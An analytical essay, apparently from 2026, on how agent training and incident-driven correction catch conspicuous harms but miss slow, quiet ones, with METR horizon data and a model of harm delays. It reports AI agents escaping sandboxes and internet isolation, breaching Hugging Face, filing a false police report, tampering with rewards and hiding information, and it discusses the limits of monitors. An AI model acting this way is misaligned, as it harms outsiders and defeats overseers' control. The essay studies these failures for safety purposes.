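OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader monitoring system for training runs. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A stored tax rate fits none of those four categories, so even a perfect version of this monitor would not flag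 it, and the problem would show up only in the invoices.

The outer loop therefore corrects conspicuous harms faster than quiet ones. Suppose a model has 50 conspicuous bad habits and 50 quiet ones, and that in each round its developer notices and trains away 80% of the conspicuous habits and 10% of the quiet ones. The developer finds 45 habits in the first round. After three rounds, on average, fewer than one conspicuous habit and about 36 quiet ones remain, and the developer finds only four in the fourth. The number found per round has fallen by 91%, but the model has only 63% fewer bad habits than it started with. Redwood Research's warning about training away only the agents that get caught also applies to the outer loop.

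### Tracing it and surviving it

Somebody also has to connect the harm to the agent. The six speedrun records were traceable because their authors cited the submission, and an entrant who had used the idea without credit could not have been traced this way. An outside organisation that receives a strange form or finds an unexplained login may be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible, but the company that ran the agent has a record of its activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broad review of model activity after which OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

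To fix the cause, the developer also has to trace the behaviour back to training. Anthropic has tried this, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia (*Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, 2026). In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had faults, including broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that an agent could exploit.

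Anthropic then deliberately trained a model in 80 real environments where it had found reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulated tests, this model tried to leave its sandbox, attack other organisations' infrastructure and change its own reward. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's released models behaved this way to a similar degree. The comparison is good evidence that faulty rewards can produce harm well outside the task that contained the fault. It doesn't establish that they caused the real incidents, and Anthropic expects other causes too.

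The outer loop can also learn only from harms that people survive and can tolerate happening once. The speedrun submission was tolerable by that standard, and OpenAI had kept the number of users small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports minimal real-world impact from the company's later cases. One category was submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the false tip was a murder report to the Philadelphia police. An armed response to a false report could injure someone, and later training could not undo the injury.

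### Taking training off the live internet

The companies have responded by keeping agents away from outsiders until later in development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

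By 18 August, OpenAI had begun to require stronger isolation for software that runs code written by its models, and more separation between risky work and the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. The company said the cost and delay to its research were great.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the next step, an "offline world" for training and evaluation. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. The models now use a cached version of the web, in which they can still learn to browse, search and use applications. On 20 September, a model found a way out of the offline world. OpenAI stopped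 frontier training, strengthened the barriers and resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company still considered training without live internet access the responsible approach.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) made a hardened sandbox without internet access the default for cybersecurity evaluations. Southern and UA.News both report that the company extended the internet cut-off to all internal evaluations in October. UA.News adds that it will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control and track what its agents do.

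Keeping training isolated takes continual work. OpenAI kept a few connections to services such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that its own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI has since patched the weaknesses and tightened its network. An OpenAI security engineer quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) says that thousands of researchers constantly create and change environments, which gives mistakes many chances to return. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically separating whole data centres from the internet would be worth the cost for a company that did it alone.

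### What the offline world leaves out

Isolation clearly protects outsiders. An agent that fills in a police form on a cached page sends nothing to the police. But the cached page has no officer who wastes an afternoon on the report, so the environment also lacks the person who would bear the cost. The table compares three settings for an agent that sends a false report because doing so helps it finish a task:

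| Where the agent sends the report | Real harm | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A live website | Yes | None, unless the grader learns of the harm in time |
| A cached copy of the site | No | None, unless a rule forbids the act |
| A simulated site with a modelled recipient | No | A deduction, if the grader counts the recipient's loss |

With live access (the first row), the agent could harm real people, but their losses didn't count in its reward. A report that takes 72 days to surface can't affect an episode that ends the same afternoon. Moving from the first row to the second therefore prevents harm and gives up almost no training signal.

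The third row requires somebody to build a simulated recipient. Suppose an agent has to find a case number, and sending a false report raises its chance of success from 60% to 70% because the reply contains a useful link. With a reward of 1 for success, the report raises the average reward by 0.1, so training favours it. If the grader deducts 0.2 for the recipient's wasted time, the report lowers the average reward by 0.1 and becomes less common. To set the deduction, the builder has to guess how a wasted afternoon compares with success at the task.

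OpenAI seems to be moving partly in this direction. In August, it wrote that it was increasing training coverage of behaviour that could cause harm when models interact with external systems, but it gave no numbers and didn't describe the tasks. Codex's simulated user was a modelled victim of this sort, but it could suffer only one kind of loss. Many kinds are possible on the live web, and the builders will know about only some of them.

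Incidents could help fill the gaps, but isolation will make them rarer during training. In OpenAI's November account, a model trains in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and then the public does. The company relies more on containment while a model's alignment is uncertain, then shifts toward relying on alignment as the model's access widens. Harm to outsiders should therefore first appear while employees are using the model, after the training that might have prevented it. Discovering the harm then is better than discovering it after public release, because there are fewer users and the company can pause access. But fixing it would mean further training for a nearly finished model or waiting for the next one.

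Agents trained only on copies may also treat real sites as copies. ITmedia reports that in the evaluations behind Anthropic's break-ins, the developers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, and in some cases a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's early analysis found that the model tended to interpret contrary evidence in ways that preserved its first assumption. An agent with long experience of harmless copies may start out believing that nothing it does online is real. Nobody appears to have tested whether offline training strengthens that belief. Training on the live web without penalties might teach much the same lesson, since the agent would lose nothing by causing harm there either.

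The effect of closed training on agents' ability is also uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. TechCrunch, as relayed by UNN, notes that nobody yet knows how well cached pages work compared with the open internet. OpenAI plans to restore access once better safeguards justify it, and it will have a commercial reason to do so if agents trained offline turn out to be worse at using websites. UA.News reports that Anthropic considers its own alignment training still insufficient for searching the web and operating a computer, the skills that bring agents into contact with outsiders.

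The speedrun would be a good test case for an offline environment. If the long-running model had worked with a copy of GitHub, it could have opened the same submission, but no other entrant would have read it or built a record on it. The model would have received the same reward as if it had posted only to Slack, unless someone had thought to check for the submission.

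## How fast episodes lengthen and how long harms take

Even an offline website with simulated readers would miss a harm that appears only after the episode ends. Longer episodes would catch more of these harms, and the tasks that agents can complete are quickly getting longer. But harms can take anywhere from seconds to decades to appear, and METR's task lengths, given in hours, don't measure how long an agent spends on the tasks.

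### METR's measurements

A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

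Earlier estimates of the growth were slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of around 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the fit that METR was using in October 2026:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
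| Fit in October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158) | 7 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Under the original trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours and improving at the newest rate, they would reach it in mid-2027.

These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the set of tasks it used until November. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated the model's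 horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The suite also has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the time for the rest.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and METR also has 31 tasks that take 16 hours each. If the model solves 20 of them, a logistic curve through the two points, with task length on a log scale, crosses 50% at about 45 hours. If it solves 23, the curve crosses at about 210 hours. Three extra successes more than quadruple the estimate because the crossing point lies beyond the longest task and must be extrapolated.

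The November suite adds much longer tasks, which should help. But Faisal reports that its human completion times are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is still rough.

The numbers are far lower for real work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

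Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers come to each task with little context, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR's tasks are also clearer than most real work. The gap limits training less than it limits what companies can safely delegate, because a company can train a model on tasks it solves only occasionally.

### A working week in ten hours

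METR writes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes a piece of code in one go where a person would write it in stages. If an agent is four times as fast, the times compare like this:

| Human working time | Calendar time for a person | Running time for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2 days | 4 hours |
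| 40 hours | 5 days | 10 hours |
| 167 hours | 1 month | 42 hours |
| 2,920 hours | About 17 months | 1 month |

Suppose somebody breaks a nightly job early in a 16-hour task. A person would find an error message the next morning and have to fix the job before going on. An agent that started at nine in the morning would finish at one in the afternoon, so its reward would already be settled when the job failed that night. The task is 16 hours long on METR's scale in both cases.

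At this speed, an agent would run for a month only on a task that takes nearly a year and a half of human work. Getting from 40-hour tasks to tasks that long would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months at METR's newest rate. If agents also doubled in speed every year, it would take about 32 months.

Running time can also be much longer than the task horizon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat app. The longest horizon METR had measured by the end of that year was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is probably because building an app involves many smaller jobs. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however long the agent took over them. The task horizon is therefore a poor guide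 to episode length, since episodes can be shorter or longer than it.

A rising horizon brings one kind of delayed consequence into training. METR includes only tasks that people can't split into independent pieces, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent practising such tasks has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices, as KLong does.

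### The price of a month

In a month-long episode, the agent may work for the whole month, or it may work for an afternoon and be graded on the result a month later. Both meet the definition of an episode because the reward isn't settled until the month ends, but they cost very different amounts.

If the agent works all month, computing is the main expense. Public figures for long runs are scarce. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let agents spend up to $10,000 per run on the NanoGPT speedrun, covering both the agent and its experiments. At $10,000 a rollout, an update that uses eight rollouts on each of 100 tasks costs $8 million, and 50 such updates cost $400 million. OpenAI's figures suggest that a month of heavy use could cost more than $10,000. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or $72,000 over 30 days. That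 use was probably spread over several agents, and OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models.

Replaying a long episode to find the cause of a harm costs even more. Suppose something fails on day 21, and the developer suspects ten actions from the first day. Trying one alternative to each action, and running each alternative forward eight times, takes 10 × 8 × 21 = 1,680 days of agent time. If a month of agent time costs $10,000, explaining that one failure costs $560,000. The runs can happen in parallel, but they still take three weeks.

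If the agent works for an afternoon and the environment then keeps running by itself, the computing bill is small and the delay is the main problem. Four consecutive updates that each wait a month for results take longer than the 3.6 months in which the task horizon doubles. Overlapping episodes would allow daily updates, but each update would learn from episodes run by a model 30 versions old, a problem that Cursor's short cycle avoids. A simulated clock, as in Vending-Bench, removes the wait if somebody can model what happens in the meantime.

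### Measured delays

The best statistics on how long a harm stays hidden come from computer intrusions. Security companies track *dwell time*, the time between an intruder entering a network and someone noticing. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response business, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives 122 days.

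Flaws that programmers introduce by accident can stay hidden for much longer. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory, reached users in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a large share of Java programs use, dates from 2013 and became public in December 2021. People remember these flaws partly because they lasted so long, so the typical flaw may surface sooner.

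The studies of agent-written code described earlier stop too soon to detect a defect like Log4Shell.

Harms in medicine can also take years to detect. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators had approved the drug based on earlier trials, much as a grader approves an agent's work based on the evidence available at the end of an episode.

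| Harm | Delay before anyone noticed |
|---|---|
| Another team's tests fail (FavorBench) | Seconds, if somebody runs them |
| Computer intrusion, median | 14 days |
| Claude's false tip to the police | 72 days |
| Espionage intrusion | 122 days |
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months |
| Heartbleed | About 2 years |
| Vioxx | About 5 years |
| Log4Shell | About 8 years |

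In most of these rows the damage began before anyone noticed it. A spy, for example, copies files from the first week. For training, the time of discovery matters more than the time the damage began, because a grader can't deduct points for damage that nobody has found. A developer who builds the environment can check for damage earlier than the victim would, because they know where to look.

### An illustrative model of delays

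No data set covers the delays of all the harms an agent might cause, so the following model is an assumption. Suppose delays are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one hour and ten years. A harm is then as likely to take between one and ten hours to show as between 100 and 1,000. Ten years is about 87,600 hours, so the share of harms that show within an episode of L hours is:

share of harms = ln L / ln 87,600

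This gives 18% for an eight-hour episode. Doubling the episode's length adds ln 2 / ln 87,600, or about 6 percentage points, whether it grows from one hour to two or from one year to two.

The slow harms may also be the worse ones, because wrong invoices pile up until somebody notices them. Suppose severity grows with the square root of the delay, so that a harm that takes 100 days to show is ten times as bad as one that takes a day. The share of total damage that shows in time is then:

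share of damage = (√L − 1) / (√87,600 − 1)

The harm must also fall on something in the environment, and the grader must count it. As a further assumption, suppose 30% of harms meet the first requirement and the grader counts half of those, which leaves 15%:

| Episode length | Harms that show in time | Damage that shows in time | Harms that affect the reward | Damage that affects the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
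| 8 hours | 18% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 45% | 4% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 month | 58% | 9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 80% | 31% | 12% | 4.7% |

A company that wanted to catch more harms could lengthen its episodes or raise coverage by improving its environment and grader. With eight-hour episodes and coverage raised from 15% to 60%, 11% of harms would affect the reward, compared with 8.7% for month-long episodes at 15% coverage. But those harms would account for about 0.4% of the damage, compared with about 1.3% for the month-long episodes. The value of longer episodes therefore depends heavily on whether slow harms are also the severe ones.

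The evidence on whether severity depends on delay is mixed. Mandiant reports that criminal groups go for immediate impact and deliberately prevent recovery, while spies aim to stay unnoticed. Ransomware can shut a hospital within a day, so some of the worst harms are quick. If severity doesn't depend on delay, the damage columns match the harm columns and an eight-hour episode looks thirty times better than it does here.

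The model treats every harmful act as if it happened at the start of the episode, which makes longer episodes look better than they are. An act on day 29 of a month has one day left in which to show its cost. If acts are spread evenly through the episode, the average share of harms that show in time becomes:

(ln L − 1 + 1/L) / ln 87,600

That is 11% for eight hours, 36% for a week and 49% for a month. Giving the agent no work in the final weeks of an episode could avoid this loss, but it would mean more waiting.

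The one-hour starting point leaves out every harm that appears within minutes. Starting the scale at one minute raises the share of harms that appear within an eight-hour episode from 18% to 40%, and each doubling of episode length then adds 4.5 points. The damage shares barely change, at 0.9% for eight hours and 9% for a month, because the quick harms are small under the square-root assumption.

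The model's median delay is about 12 days, close to Mandiant's figure of 14 days for intrusions. A match on one kind of harm can't confirm the whole distribution, but it suggests that the middle isn't unreasonable. The flat 15% is probably too generous to long episodes, because a harm that takes five years to show is more likely than a crash to reach people nobody thought to simulate.

If episode length doubled as fast as the task horizon, episodes would grow from eight hours to a week in about 16 months and to a month in about 23. In the model, the share of harms that appear in time to affect the reward would rise from 18% to 58% in two years. This is the strongest case that training will catch up, but it assumes that running time keeps pace with the horizon even though agents are getting faster, and that companies will wait a month for each result. Longer episodes would also do nothing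 about the 15%.

### Whether capability lengthens the delay

So far the harms have stayed the same while the agents improved, but a more capable agent might also cause harms that take longer to show. Intruders are a partial comparison, since the skilled ones stay hidden longest. Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time largely to a subset of attackers who remain undetected for long periods, often on network edge devices that lack standard monitoring. The comparison applies best to an agent trying to avoid notice, as the loan agent did when it hid nationality in its summaries. An agent that isn't trying to hide can still leave changes in places nobody watches, if it has access to them.

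Agents are also doing more work per person. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent computing in October than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users more than doubled theirs. If a researcher keeps spending two hours a day checking agents' output while that output doubles, each change gets half as much attention, and a subtle mistake probably goes unnoticed for longer.

Another reason is that agents seem to improve fastest at work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to that bar, whereas a year earlier every model fell clearly below it. If mistakes that a test can catch disappear first, the remaining ones will take longer on average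 to show their effects, just as bad habits that are hard to notice outlast obvious ones when developers learn from incidents.

Using more copies of the same model can shorten the delay. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody reads a company's code and spots the stored tax rate. With one copy, that takes nearly three years on average. If 1,000 companies have the same flaw, somebody spots it within two days on average, and the developer can warn the rest. This works only when the discoveries are independent. If nobody reads the code and the government changes the tax rate on 1 January, all 1,000 companies send wrong invoices on the same morning. The delay is then as long as with one copy, and the damage is 1,000 times as large.

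Detection also improves over time, sometimes with the help of AI. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's report, puts the median dwell time in 2015 at 146 days, about ten times the present figure. Intruders presumably improved over that decade too, so defenders improved faster. OpenAI's agents have an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, compared with 25% at writing inference code, which runs finished models. Monitoring a training run is easier than looking for a harm nobody has described, but the 79% rate suggests that monitoring can grow along with the agents' output. OpenAI also reports that its staff's working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

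Greater capability probably shortens the delay for harms that leave a trace in a searchable record. It may not change the delay for harms that depend on an outside event. The invoices go wrong on the day the tax rate changes, whether the edit took the agent an hour or a minute, unless somebody finds the stored rate first.
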